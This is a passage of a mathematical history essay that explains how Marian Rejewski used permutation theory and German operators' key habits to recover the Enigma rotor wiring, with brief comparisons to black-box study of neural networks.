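# Recovering a machine's hidden wiring from its outputs: Rejewski's solution of Enigma and black-box interpretability of neural networks

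## The Enigma machine and the problem of seeing inside a black box

Cryptologists who intercept messages from a cipher machine they have never seen must try to work out the inside of the machine from its output. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem when they can send text to a language model and read the reply, but cannot open the files that hold the model. One famous success in cryptology began in December 1932, when Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau in Warsaw, started to work out the secret wiring of the German army's Enigma without having the army's version of the machine. He used intercepted messages, a commercial Enigma the bureau had bought, and stolen tables of German settings that French intelligence passed on.

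Anyone who knew Enigma's wiring could trace any letter through it by hand, so finding the parts was nearly the same as understanding the machine. A neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, has its own equivalent of wiring, but a person can have the complete list of its billions of numbers and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Any comparison with Enigma therefore has to distinguish recovering the parts from explaining what they do.

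### One key press

The German engineer Arthur Scherbius invented Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine that private firms could buy in the 1920s. According to Crypto Museum's *Enigma I*, the German army introduced its version, which had a plugboard at the front, in 1930. In his memoir *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, published in English in 1981, Rejewski described a machine the size of a portable typewriter, with 26 lettered keys and, in place of type bars, 26 small lamps labelled with the same letters. An operator pressed the key for a letter of the message, saw a different letter light up, and wrote that one down.

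Pressing a key first turned the right-hand rotor by one twenty-sixth of a circle and then closed a circuit. Current ran from the key to the plugboard, a panel on which, in 1932, six cables swapped six pairs of letters and left the other fourteen letters unchanged. It then passed through the entry drum, a fixed disc that joined the plugboard to the right-hand rotor, and through the three rotors from right to left. Each rotor was an ebonite disc with 26 contacts on each face. Insulated wires inside it joined the contacts on one face to those on the other in an irregular order, so current entering at one letter generally left at another. After the left-hand rotor, the current reached the reflector, which had contacts on one face only, joined in pairs by thirteen wires. The current entered at one contact and left at its partner, then went back through the rotors by a different route, through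 the entry drum and plugboard, and on to a lamp.

The wiring is now public, listed in Crypto Museum's *Enigma wiring*, so anyone can trace a real key press. In this example, the machine has rotors I, II and III from left to right, the pre-war reflector, and the alphabet ring on each rotor in its first position. One plugboard cable joins A and T, and no cable is connected to I or S. The operator presses T twice. All three windows show A while the current flows on the first press, and the right-hand rotor has moved to B for the second.

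| Part | First press | Second press |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard | T → A | T → A |
| Entry drum | A → A | A → A |
| Right-hand rotor (III) | A → B | A → C |
| Middle rotor (II) | B → J | C → D |
| Left-hand rotor (I) | J → Z | D → F |
| Reflector | Z → D | F → L |
| Left-hand rotor, backwards | D → G | L → E |
| Middle rotor, backwards | G → R | E → Z |
| Right-hand rotor, backwards | R → I | Z → S |
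| Entry drum | I → I | S → S |
| Plugboard | I → I | S → S |

The same key lights I and then S, although only one part has moved. After the turn, current arriving at position A meets the rotor's contact B. The wire from B leads to contact D, but the rotor has shifted by one place, so contact D is now at position C. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Technical Details of the Enigma Machine* shows the same effect in rotor I, which sends A to E in one position and to J in the next.

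The other two rotors mostly stood still. A notch on the right-hand rotor's ring let a pawl push the middle rotor forward once in every 26 presses, and a notch on the middle rotor did the same for the left-hand one. But a middle rotor that had just reached its own notch moved again on the next press, so the windows could show KDQ, KER and LFS in succession. Six presses in a row contain only five steps from one press to the next, so the middle rotor stayed still throughout about four times in five. In those cases, an analyst could treat everything to the left of the right-hand rotor as one unchanging block.

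Read from the bottom up with the arrows reversed, the first column shows the path for the key I, which lights T. The wires carry current in either direction and the reflector joins its contacts in pairs, so if T lights I at some setting, I lights T at the same setting. A letter cannot light its own lamp, because the reflector never returns the current along the wire it came in by. Every setting therefore divides the alphabet into 13 pairs and swaps the letters in each pair. This pairing helped the operators, because a receiver whose machine had the same setting could type in the cipher text and read the message off the lamps. Casselman (2009), in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, remarks that it also simplified the Allies' task enormously.

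### What stayed the same and what changed

Rejewski counted three secrets in the military Enigma. The first was the wiring inside the drums (the rotors, the reflector and the entry drum). The entry drum connected the letters in alphabetical order in the army's machine and in keyboard order in the commercial one. The drum wiring was the same in every army machine, because any unit had to be able to write to any other. In 1932 there were three rotors and one reflector. The army introduced a new reflector in November 1937 and added two rotors in December 1938.

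The second secret was the daily key, which operators looked up in a table printed for a month at a time. It specified the order of the rotors, the position of the alphabet ring on each, the plugboard pairs, and the rotors' starting position. Some settings lasted longer than a day, such as the rotor order, which in 1932 changed only once a quarter. The third secret was the message key, three letters that the operator chose for each message and sent, enciphered twice, at the start of it.

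These secrets differ enormously in how many possibilities they allow. The wires of one rotor can join its contacts in 26! (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1) ways, or 403,291,461,126,605,635,584,000,000. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 13 billion years to try them all. A reflector, which connects its contacts in pairs, allows 7,905,853,580,625 wirings. The rotors have far fewer settings. Three rotors fit on the shaft in six orders and each has 26 positions, which makes 6 × 26³ = 105,456. According to Rejewski, the specialists of the German Cipher Bureau thought this was too few, so they added the plugboard, on which six cables allow 100,391,791,500 arrangements. They then believed that an enemy who captured a machine would still be unable to read any messages without the daily key.

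The wiring had far too many possibilities for anyone to find it by trying them, but it was the one secret that didn't change. A daily key was useless to the Poles once that day's traffic had passed, whereas they could use intercepts from both September and October to work out the wiring of the same rotors.

### Permutations on six letters

A plugboard, a rotor, a reflector and a whole Enigma at one setting each send every letter to exactly one letter, and never send two letters to the same one. Mathematicians call such a rule a permutation. In *The Theorem that Won the War*, Suzuki shrinks the alphabet to six letters and draws a rotor that sends a to b, b to c, c to f, d to e, e to d and f to a. We call this permutation N.

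Applying N repeatedly to a gives b, c, f and then a again, while d and e change places. These closed loops are the cycles of N, usually written in brackets as N = (a b c f)(d e). Their lengths, here 4 and 2, are the cycle structure of N. The inverse of N, written N⁻¹, undoes N, and its cycles are those of N read backwards. A rotor acts as N on the current's way in and as N⁻¹ on the way back.

Applying two permutations one after the other gives a third, called their product. Take a six-letter reflector R = (a d)(b e)(c f). In the product NR, a letter goes through N first and R second, so a becomes b and then e. Doing this for all six letters gives NR = (a e)(b f d)(c), where (c) means that c returns to itself. The order matters, since RN = (a e c)(b d)(f). Rejewski wrote products in the order in which the current passes through the parts. Some modern texts, including Cash's lecture notes *Permutations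 and Enigma*, use right-to-left products, so their formulas for the same machine list the permutations in the reverse of Rejewski's order.

A toy Enigma passes each letter through the rotor, into the reflector, and back through the rotor, so its permutation is NRN⁻¹. The rotor turns a into b, the reflector turns b into e, and the rotor, in reverse, turns e into d. The full permutation is (a d)(b c)(e f), which has three swaps, just as R does. A permutation of the form NRN⁻¹ is called a conjugate of R, and it always has the same cycle structure as R. Cash gives a one-line proof. In Rejewski's order, if N sends p to x and q to y, and R takes x to y, then the conjugate takes p to q. Every cycle in R therefore reappears in the conjugate with only its letters relabelled.

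Turning a rotor is also a conjugation. In *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980), Rejewski described the turn with a permutation P that sends each letter to the next one in the alphabet and the last letter to the first. On six letters, P = (a b c d e f), and the rotor after one step acts as PNP⁻¹ = (a b e f)(c d). The step changes the letters in each loop but keeps the loop lengths, 4 and 2. After the step, the toy machine swaps a with b instead of with d.

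The rule also works in the other direction. If two permutations have the same cycle structure, some relabelling turns one into the other. We can find it by writing the cycles of one under the cycles of the other, matched by length, and reading off the vertical pairs. The answer is seldom unique, because a cycle can begin at any of its letters. For (a b c f)(d e) and (a b e f)(c d), there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible relabellings, and we can't tell from the two permutations alone which one a machine used.

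The real machine only adds more parts. With S for the plugboard, H for the entry drum, N, M and L for the right-hand, middle and left-hand rotors and R for the reflector, Rejewski wrote the path of the current, leaving the turning aside, as

SHNMLRL⁻¹M⁻¹N⁻¹H⁻¹S⁻¹.

The whole machine's permutation is R conjugated by the product SHNML. Since R consists of 13 swaps, so does this permutation, however the cables are plugged and the rotors are set.

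### A neural network in the same terms

A neural network is also a chain of parts between an input and an output, though its parts do arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, and each part, or layer, turns one list into another. A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. In many networks the sum then passes through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −4 and constant −1 turns the inputs 2 and 1 into 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 1 give 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights and constants, adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the ones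 its makers want.

Unlike Enigma's rotors, ReLU loses information. Each rotor performs a permutation, so anyone who knows the wiring can run Enigma backwards from the lamp to the key. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so the output alone does not show whether the sum was −2 or −200.

A language model is a network that works on text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The layers then transform these lists. In most current models, some layers also carry information from one token to another, and a smoother, related function replaces ReLU. The number of values in the final list, or vector, is the model's hidden dimension. From this vector the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If there were only three candidates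 for the next token, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again.

The weights correspond to the wiring. They stay the same from one reply to the next as long as the company running the model keeps the same version in service, while the input text changes every time. A rotor has only 26 wires, each of which can end at one of 26 contacts, while a large language model has billions of weights, each of which can take thousands of values or more.

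### What an observer can see

An investigator with white-box access to a model can read its weights and its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs, and even the outputs may be incomplete. For example, someone using a chatbot through its website sees the chosen tokens but not the logits used to choose them.

How much an investigator can learn about a machine from outside depends a good deal on whether they know how the inputs are related or can choose them. Unstructured traffic, the least useful kind of evidence, is output produced for other people's purposes from inputs with no known relation to one another. The main text of an Enigma message was close to this for a reader who could not guess the underlying German. Structured observations are outputs whose inputs are related in a known way. For example, an analyst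 may know that two cipher letters stand for the same plain letter without knowing which letter it is. Chosen queries, where the investigator picks the input, are the most useful. Someone with a working Enigma could press A at one setting after another and note which lamps lit. A researcher can send a language model two prompts that differ in a single word, or give a small network two inputs that differ by a millionth.

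Rejewski had structured observations but not full black-box access, because he neither chose nor saw what the German operators typed. The structure came from the German army's procedure, which had every operator encipher the message key twice in succession. The first and fourth letters of each message therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

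## What the repeated message key gave away, 1932

Every operator in the German army's radio network began with his rotors in the same starting position, set by the daily key. For each message he chose three letters as the message key, typed them twice from that position, and wrote down the six letters that lit up. He then turned the rotors until the windows showed the message key and enciphered the text. Tůma's *Permutation Groups and the Solution of German Enigma Cipher* gives the example of an operator who picks hts. Typing htshts lights nevgwy, typing hello from the new position lights bptqs, and the radio operator sends nev gwy bptqs. The receiver types the first six letters from the daily starting position, reads htshts, turns his rotors to hts and types the rest.

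Without message keys, every message of the day would have started at the same rotor position. The first letters of all the messages would have gone through one fixed permutation, the second letters through another, and so on. An analyst with enough messages could have solved each of these simple substitutions separately. Rejewski recalled that he and his colleagues solved a Swiss machine of the Enigma type this way in France in 1940. Message keys gave the texts different starting positions, but every operator still enciphered the key itself from the same position that day.

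The Germans repeated the key because radio reception was often poor, and a receiver with a garbled key would lose the whole message. If the opening came out as htshtr, he knew there was an error and could try both hts and htr. Tůma points out that the 1932 procedure broke two maxims of cryptology, which forbid enciphering two different messages with the same key and enciphering the same message twice with different keys. It broke the second because the right-hand rotor had moved on three places by the time the operator typed a letter of the key again. Most networks gave up the common starting position on 15 September 1938, but their operators still typed each key twice.

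According to Tůma, statistical tests on the intercepts showed that the first six letters had a special role, and Rejewski thought it obvious that they were a key enciphered twice. The repetition is visible in the cipher text alone. *The Enigma* (Pommerening, 1999) lists 65 of these six-letter openings from one day. All three that begin with z have y as their fourth letter. Whenever u is the second letter, m is the fifth, and whenever w is the third, p is the sixth.

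### One arrow from each pair of letters

Rejewski used the letters A to F for the permutations that the whole machine performed at the six successive positions. Each permutation swapped the 26 letters in 13 pairs. The six permutations were the same for every message of the day because every operator began from the same setting. Rejewski knew neither the permutations nor the message keys.

One of his examples is a message that opens dmq vbn. If x is the unknown first letter of its message key, then pressing x at the first position lit d, so A swaps x and d. Pressing x again at the fourth position lit v, so D swaps x and v. Applying A to d gives x, and applying D to x gives v. The product AD therefore sends d to v, both intercepted letters, whatever x was.

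The second and fifth letters give an arrow of BE in the same way, and the third and sixth give an arrow of CF. To show how the arrows link up, Rejewski used three openings that he admitted were somewhat artificially chosen.

| Opening | AD | BE | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| dmq vbn | d → v | m → b | q → n |
| von puy | v → p | o → u | n → y |
| puc fmq | p → f | u → m | c → q |

The arrows in the AD column join into the chain d v p f, those in the BE column into o u m b, and those in the CF column into c q n y. Further messages lengthened each chain until it came back to its first letter and closed into a cycle. For the day in his example, Rejewski arrived at these cycles, which he wrote without spaces between the letters:

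AD = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

BE = (blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)(cgy)(axt)(k)(d)

CF = (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)

He called these three products the characteristic of the day, because their form generally differed from one day to the next.

A complete characteristic requires all 26 letters to appear in each of the first three places. *The Polish Codebreakers*, a textbook chapter, compares this to the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. If operators picked letters at random, the first letter would always be new, and the last missing one would take 26 more messages on average. Every letter would appear in one particular place after an average of 26/26 + 26/25 + ... + 26/1, or about 100, messages. Covering all three places would take about 130.

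Rejewski needed fewer keys. He put the number at about 80 in his 1980 paper and about 60 in his 1981 memoir, while *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, a later reconstruction of his work, gives 80 to 100. On average, about one letter would still be missing from each place after 80 random keys, and two or three after 60. If only one arrow is missing, an analyst can fill it in at once, because it must run from the only letter with no arrow leaving it to the only letter with no arrow arriving.

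### Why the cycles come in pairs

In all three products, the cycles come in pairs of equal length. AD, for example, has two cycles of ten letters, two of two and two of one. Rejewski proved that this is true of the product of any two permutations that each swap all the letters in pairs.

The proof starts with any letter a₁. X swaps a₁ with some letter a₂, Y swaps a₂ with some a₃, X swaps a₃ with some a₄, and so on. The alphabet is finite, so the chain must eventually repeat a letter. The first letter to repeat must be a₁, because every later letter already has both its X partner and its Y partner beside it in the chain. Since a₁ already has its X partner, a₂, the link that closes the chain belongs to Y. The letters a₁ to a₂ₖ therefore form a ring of an even number of letters, with links alternating between X and Y.

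The product XY moves each letter two places around this ring, along an X link and then a Y link. From a₁, X leads to a₂ and Y then leads to a₃, so the odd-numbered letters form a cycle that runs a₁, a₃, a₅ and so on back to a₁. From a₂, X leads back to a₁ and Y then leads to a₂ₖ, so the even-numbered letters form a second cycle in the opposite direction. Each cycle has k letters. Any letters left over form rings of their own, to which the same argument applies. If X and Y share a swap, the ring has only two letters and gives two cycles of one letter each.

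Casselman gives an eight-letter example with S = (a h)(g f)(c b)(e d) and T = (a d)(b f)(e c)(g h). Starting from a and applying S and T in turn gives the ring a, h, g, f, b, c, e, d. The product ST consists of two cycles, (a g b e), which takes every other letter of the ring forwards, and (h d c f), which takes the rest backwards.

The theorem also helps complete a characteristic with two arrows missing. There are two ways to connect the loose ends. Switching from one to the other either merges two cycles or splits one in two, so the number of cycles changes by one. Because cycles come in pairs, their number must be even, so only one of the two ways is possible.

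### From three products to 7,020 candidates

To recover the separate permutations, Rejewski used the theorem in reverse. In the proof, X swaps each letter with a neighbour on the ring, and the two letters end up in different cycles. An analyst with two cycles of equal length can therefore write one out, write the other backwards underneath, and read the swaps of X from the columns. The swaps of Y are on the diagonals, joining each lower letter to the upper letter one column to the right.

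The cycles do not show where the lower row should begin. The cycles (b c) and (r w) allow two possibilities. If A swaps b with r and c with w, then D must swap r with c and w with b. If A instead swaps b with w and c with r, then D must swap w with c and r with b. Both versions send b to c, c to b, r to w and w to r, as the messages require. For two cycles of n letters each, there are n possible starting points. *Representing Random Permutations as the Product of Two Involutions* (2015) proves that these give the only solutions that swap letters of one cycle with letters of the other (an involution is a permutation that undoes itself).

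No cycle length in the example occurs more than twice within a product, so it is always clear which cycles belong together, and multiplication gives the count.

| Product | Lengths of the paired cycles | Possible factorisations |
|---|---|---|
| AD | 10, 2, 1 | 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 |
| BE | 9, 3, 1 | 9 × 3 × 1 = 27 |
| CF | 13 | 13 |

The factorisations of the three products are independent, so there are 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 possible sets of the six permutations. Before the intercepts, A alone could have been any of the nearly eight trillion ways to pair off 26 letters. The characteristic reduced these to 20, each of which also determined D.

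If the operators had picked their keys at random, more openings from the same day could not have reduced the 7,020 candidates. Once the three products were complete, every further message would only have repeated arrows Rejewski already had, and all 7,020 fit those arrows equally well. To choose among them, he needed information about the message keys themselves.

### The operators' habits

Rejewski supposed that operators who had to think of three letters many times a day would often type the same letter three times, such as aaa or bbb. He wrote in his memoir that this was only a hypothesis at first, and that it luckily turned out to be true.

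Repeated openings gave some reason to suspect such habits. Two messages sent on the same day begin with the same six letters only if their operators chose the same message key. There are 17,576 possible keys, so 65 keys chosen at random would include a repeat only about one time in nine. Pommerening's list of 65 openings contains only 40 different ones, and 18 of those occur more than once. The most frequent, syx scw, occurs five times.

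The opening syx scw is consistent with the message key aaa. If that is the key, A swaps a with s, B swaps a with y, and C swaps a with x. The theorem requires the two letters of each swap to lie in different cycles of the same length, and all three swaps meet this requirement. In AD, a and s are the two one-letter cycles, so A must swap them, and every message key that begins with a must give an opening that begins with s. In BE, a lies in (a x t) and y in (c g y), the two three-letter cycles. In CF, a and x lie in different 13-letter cycles.

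Two other openings that begin with s, sug smf and sjm spo, can't be aaa. B would have to swap a with u in the first and with j in the second, but u and j are each in a cycle of nine letters, while a is in a cycle of three. Of the 17,576 possible combinations for the first three letters, only 1 × 3 × 13 = 39 are compatible with aaa, so passing the test is some evidence for the guess, although it doesn't prove it.

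The guess is enough to determine C and F completely. Write the first cycle of CF from left to right and the second backwards, with x under a:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | a | b | v | i | k | t | j | g | f | c | q | n | y |
| Second cycle, backwards | x | l | h | e | r | z | u | d | o | m | s | p | w |

The columns are the swaps of C: a with x, b with l, v with h, and so on up to y with w. The diagonals are the swaps of F: x with b, l with v, h with i, continuing until w in the last column pairs with a in the first. Multiplying C and F checks the reading. For example, C sends a to x and F sends x to b, which matches the arrow from a to b in CF.

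The same guess puts y under a in the three-letter cycles of BE, so B swaps a with y, x with g and t with c. The guess fixes one alignment out of 13 and another out of three, which reduces the 7,020 candidates to 180.

Rejewski could now decipher parts of other message keys and look for familiar patterns. *Rejewski's method for recovering the Enigma message password* (2006), a handout for a course taught by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, next uses an opening whose second and third letters both decipher as c. This opening is wtm rao in Pommerening's list, where it occurs three times. If the full key is ccc, then A swaps c with w, which settles the two-letter cycles and leaves 90 candidates.

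The opening sjm spo, for which the guess aaa failed, now deciphers as a?c. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* takes it to be abc, which means B swaps b with j. This aligns the nine-letter cycles and leaves ten candidates. Two further openings test the work without any new guess, with rjl deciphering as bbb and auq as sss. A wrong alignment of the nine-letter cycles would have made the middle letter of both wrong.

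Only the ten-letter cycles of AD remain. The opening ldr hde deciphers as ?kk, and if its key is kkk, A swaps k with l. With that alignment all six permutations are complete:

| Permutation | Letters swapped |
|---|---|
| A | as, br, cw, di, ev, fh, gn, jo, kl, my, pt, qx, uz |
| B | ay, bj, ct, dk, ei, fn, gx, hl, mp, ow, qr, su, vz |
| C | ax, bl, cm, dg, ei, fo, hv, ju, kr, np, qs, tz, wy |
| D | as, bw, cr, dj, ep, ft, gq, hk, iv, lx, mo, nz, uy |
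| E | ac, bp, dk, ez, fh, gt, io, jl, ms, nq, rv, uw, xy |
| F | aw, bx, co, df, ek, gu, hi, jz, lv, mq, ns, py, rt |

The alignments depend on four guesses, any of which could have been wrong. The handout's advice is to go back and try another guess as soon as the results become inconsistent. The best evidence that these four are right comes from the rest of the day's traffic. Pommerening deciphers all 40 different keys in his list, and every one follows a pattern. Eighteen are one letter typed three times, twenty are runs of neighbouring keys on the Enigma keyboard, such as qwe, rfv and bnm, and the last two are abc and uvw. Only one in 676 possible keys has three identical letters, so a wrong solution would be very unlikely to produce a list like this.

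The Germans later forbade keys of three identical letters. According to Rejewski, the operators then began to avoid even a double letter, and this habit was also enough to identify the keys. Among random keys, about one in nine contains some letter twice. A badly wrong candidate solution turns the day's keys into more or less random letters, so with 80 messages it should produce about nine keys with a repeated letter, while the true one produces hardly any. Rejewski thought that people cannot imitate chance perfectly, and that part of a cryptologist's job was to find and use their deviations from it. In his 1980 paper, he wrote that a cryptologist generally does not know the operators' preferences before breaking the cipher, and makes up for this with long tests, imagination and sometimes a little luck.

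### Six permutations without any wiring

For this stage, Rejewski needed a common starting position, a repeated key and some predictable operators. He did not need to know the daily key or the wiring of any rotor. The method worked whether or not the middle rotor moved during the six key presses, because the theorem only requires each of the six permutations to swap the letters in pairs, and the reflector guaranteed this at any setting.

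Rejewski still could not read a message, because he might know that an operator had turned his rotors to abc but had no rotors to turn himself. But permutations A to F contained everything he would have learned by setting a German machine to that day's starting position and pressing all 26 keys at each of the next six positions. He called these permutations a bonus and said the Germans would have done better not to encipher their message keys at all. The six permutations differed only because the rotors had moved between key presses. With equations for that movement and the plugboard settings from the French documents, he could start to look for the wiring.

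## From six permutations to the rotor wiring, 1932 to 1939

Permutations A to F belonged to six successive key presses from the day's starting position. On about four days in five, only the right-hand rotor moved between those presses, one place each time. Rejewski could therefore write all six permutations in terms of the same few parts.

P is again one step along the alphabet, so P² is two steps forward and P⁻¹ is one step back. Let N be the wiring of the right-hand rotor as it stood before the first press. The rotor turned before the current flowed, so it acted as PNP⁻¹ on the first press, as P²NP⁻² on the second, and so on. With S for the plugboard, H for the entry drum, M and L for the middle and left-hand rotors and R for the reflector, Rejewski had these equations:

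A = SH · PNP⁻¹ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · PN⁻¹P⁻¹ · H⁻¹S⁻¹

B = SH · P²NP⁻² · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P²N⁻¹P⁻² · H⁻¹S⁻¹

C = SH · P³NP⁻³ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P³N⁻¹P⁻³ · H⁻¹S⁻¹

D = SH · P⁴NP⁻⁴ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P⁴N⁻¹P⁻⁴ · H⁻¹S⁻¹

E = SH · P⁵NP⁻⁵ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P⁵N⁻¹P⁻⁵ · H⁻¹S⁻¹

F = SH · P⁶NP⁻⁶ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P⁶N⁻¹P⁻⁶ · H⁻¹S⁻¹

Only the powers of P differ from line to line. Rejewski knew P and the six permutations on the left, so the six unknowns were S, H, N, M, L and R.

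### Removing the parts one at a time

M, L and R appear only in the block MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹, which is the same in every line. Rejewski replaced the block with a single letter, Q, which cut the unknowns to four. He called Q a fictitious reflector. From the right-hand rotor's side, the two still rotors and the reflector together behave like one reflector, since Q is a conjugate of R and so consists of 13 swaps. The method needed a day on which the middle rotor stayed still, because otherwise Q would have changed partway through the six lines.

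The next component to account for was the plugboard. Rejewski recounts in his 1980 paper that in December 1932 the French supplied tables of German keys that included the plugboard connections. For the day in the worked example, *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* lists six cables, which swap a with p, b with l, c with z, f with h, j with k and q with u.

We assume for now that the entry drum joined the letters in alphabetical order, so H changes nothing and can be left out. Rejewski arrived at this assumption only after a mistake that set him back, described later in this section.

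With S known and H gone, he could move S and the outer powers of P to the left-hand side, where everything was known. He named the results U to Z:

U = P⁻¹S⁻¹ASP = NP⁻¹QPN⁻¹

V = P⁻²S⁻¹BSP² = NP⁻²QP²N⁻¹

W = P⁻³S⁻¹CSP³ = NP⁻³QP³N⁻¹

X = P⁻⁴S⁻¹DSP⁴ = NP⁻⁴QP⁴N⁻¹

Y and Z follow the same pattern. Each calculation only relabels letters. U is A with every letter replaced by its plugboard partner, if it has one, and then moved one place along the alphabet. For example, A swaps a with s. The plugboard turns a into p and leaves s unchanged, and the step forward turns p and s into q and t, so U swaps q with t. After the plugboard, the letters move two places to get V from B, three to get W from C, and four to get X from D.

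| Permutation | Letters swapped |
|---|---|
| U | ax, bu, ck, dr, ej, fw, gi, ho, lp, ms, nz, qt, vy |
| V | ar, bv, co, dh, ex, fl, gk, iz, jp, mn, qy, su, tw |
| W | as, bz, cp, dq, eo, fw, gj, hl, iy, kr, mu, nt, vx |
| X | ap, bf, cu, dv, ei, gr, ho, jn, ky, lx, mz, qs, tw |

Two unknowns remained, N and Q. Rejewski multiplied neighbouring permutations, which brings an N⁻¹ and an N together in the middle, where they cancel:

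UV = NP⁻¹(QP⁻¹QP)PN⁻¹

VW = NP⁻²(QP⁻¹QP)P²N⁻¹

WX = NP⁻³(QP⁻¹QP)P³N⁻¹

All three lines contain the same bracket, and Q appears nowhere else. To get from one line to the next, we only have to put one more P⁻¹ before the bracket and one more P after it. Conjugating by NPN⁻¹ does exactly this. If we write K for NPN⁻¹, then

VW = K⁻¹(UV)K and WX = K⁻¹(VW)K.

Q has disappeared, and K is the only unknown. It is the relabelling that turns UV into VW and also turns VW into WX.

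The same K also turns U into V, but U and V each consist of 13 swaps, and Rejewski calculated that one such permutation can be relabelled as another in 2¹³ × 13!, or 51,011,754,393,600, ways. The products narrow the choice of K because they usually have longer cycles, which allow far fewer relabellings.

### One relabelling out of 338

In the example, all three products consist of two cycles of 13 letters:

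UV = (aepftybsnikod)(rhcgzmuvqwljx)

VW = (akjcevzydlwnu)(smtfhqibxopgr)

WX = (aqvloikgnwbmc)(puzftjryehxds)

Writing the cycles of VW under those of UV gives the candidates for K. The letter a can go to any of the 26 letters, and this choice fixes where the other 12 letters in its cycle go. The letter r can then go to any of the 13 letters in the remaining cycle of VW. The first equation therefore allows 26 × 13 = 338 candidates for K.

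Rejewski planned to list the candidates from each equation and look for the one in both lists. According to *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, he found this tedious and shortened it with tricks he didn't disclose. One possible shortcut is to test candidates against single arrows of the second equation. VW sends a to k, so WX must send K's image of a to K's image of k. Suppose K sends a to k. In the first cycle of UV, k comes ten places after a, so its image comes ten places after k in the cycle of VW, which is n. WX would then have to send k to n, but it sends k to g, so K can't send a to k.

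Only four of the 26 choices for a pass this test: c, o, s and y. A second arrow of VW, from y to d, rules out c, o and s. K must therefore send a to y, which fixes its effect on the whole first cycle and makes it send d to z. A third arrow then places the other cycle without any search. VW sends d to l and WX sends z to f, so K must send l to f. Only one of the 338 candidates is left:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
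|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UV, one cycle | a | e | p | f | t | y | b | s | n | i | k | o | d |
| VW, one cycle | y | d | l | w | n | u | a | k | j | c | e | v | z |
| WX, one cycle | u | z | f | t | j | r | y | e | h | x | d | s | p |
| UV, other cycle | r | h | c | g | z | m | u | v | q | w | l | j | x |
| VW, other cycle | i | b | x | o | p | g | r | s | m | t | f | h | q |
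| WX, other cycle | c | a | q | v | l | o | i | k | g | n | w | b | m |

Each letter in a UV or VW row is above its image under K. For example, a is above y in the first row, and y is above u in the second, so K sends a to y and y to u. Following K all the way round gives

K = (ayuricxqmgovskedzplfwtnjhb).

This is a single loop of all 26 letters, as it should be, because K is a conjugate of P, which is also a single loop of 26.

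Since K = NPN⁻¹, the same technique gives N. Write P, which is just the alphabet, under K and read off the vertical pairs. N sends a to a, y to b, u to c, r to d, and so on. Rearranged in alphabetical order, this is the wiring of the rotor:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right face | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k | l | m |
| Left face | a | z | f | p | o | t | j | y | e | x | n | s | i |
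| Right face | n | o | p | q | r | s | t | u | v | w | x | y | z |
| Left face | w | k | r | h | d | m | v | c | l | u | g | b | q |

This calculation did not use permutations E and F, so they can serve as a check on it. With N known, solving each of the six equations for Q gives the same 13 swaps: ak, by, co, di, em, fz, gu, hl, jx, nw, pv, qr and st.

The example illustrates the method, but its rotor was not one the German army used in 1932. That rotor connects neighbouring contacts d and e to neighbouring contacts p and o. None of the wirings that Crypto Museum lists for rotors I, II and III connects two neighbouring contacts on one face to two neighbouring contacts on the other, and turning one face against the other cannot create such a pair.

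### Twenty-six versions of the same rotor

A cycle can begin at any of its letters, so when we write P under K, it could also start with b, c or any other letter. Each starting letter gives a different N, 26 in all, and each N satisfies all six equations with its own version of Q. The 26 versions correspond to one rotor with its left face turned through different angles against its right face. Rejewski thought the choice did not matter much at this stage and left the exact angle until later.

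More messages of the same kind could not have settled it. If a mechanic turned the left face of the right-hand rotor by three places, and the right face of the middle rotor by three places to compensate, N would become NP³ in the equations and M would become P⁻³M. Powers of P can be multiplied in any order, so the two turns would cancel at every position of both rotors. Such a change is a symmetry of the machine, because the altered machine would encipher every message exactly as the original did as long as the rotors stayed in this order.

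The symmetry breaks when the rotors change places, because the two altered faces no longer meet. The French tables covered September and October 1932, and the army changed the rotor order between the two months because a new quarter began on 1 October. The new order put a different rotor on the right, so Rejewski could use the same method on October's messages to find a second rotor. This was fortunate but not very unlikely, because four of the five possible new orders would have changed the right-hand rotor.

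Rejewski wrote that he found the third rotor, the reflector, the angles of the faces and the points at which the rotors turned their neighbours without great trouble, but he did not explain how. Paño Badía (2017), in *El uso de permutaciones para encontrar el cableado de la máquina Enigma*, a mathematics dissertation at the University of Zaragoza, filled in these steps with data from a simulated machine. In her example, two rotors take turns on the right and the third is always on the left. She compares one day from each of the two rotor orders to find the angles for the first two rotors, 21 places for one and 4 for the other, and can then remove both rotors from the equations. The left-hand rotor does not move during a message opening, but it starts in different positions on different days, and data from four days are enough to find its wiring up to a rotation. With one more day's data she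 finds the reflector, also up to a rotation.

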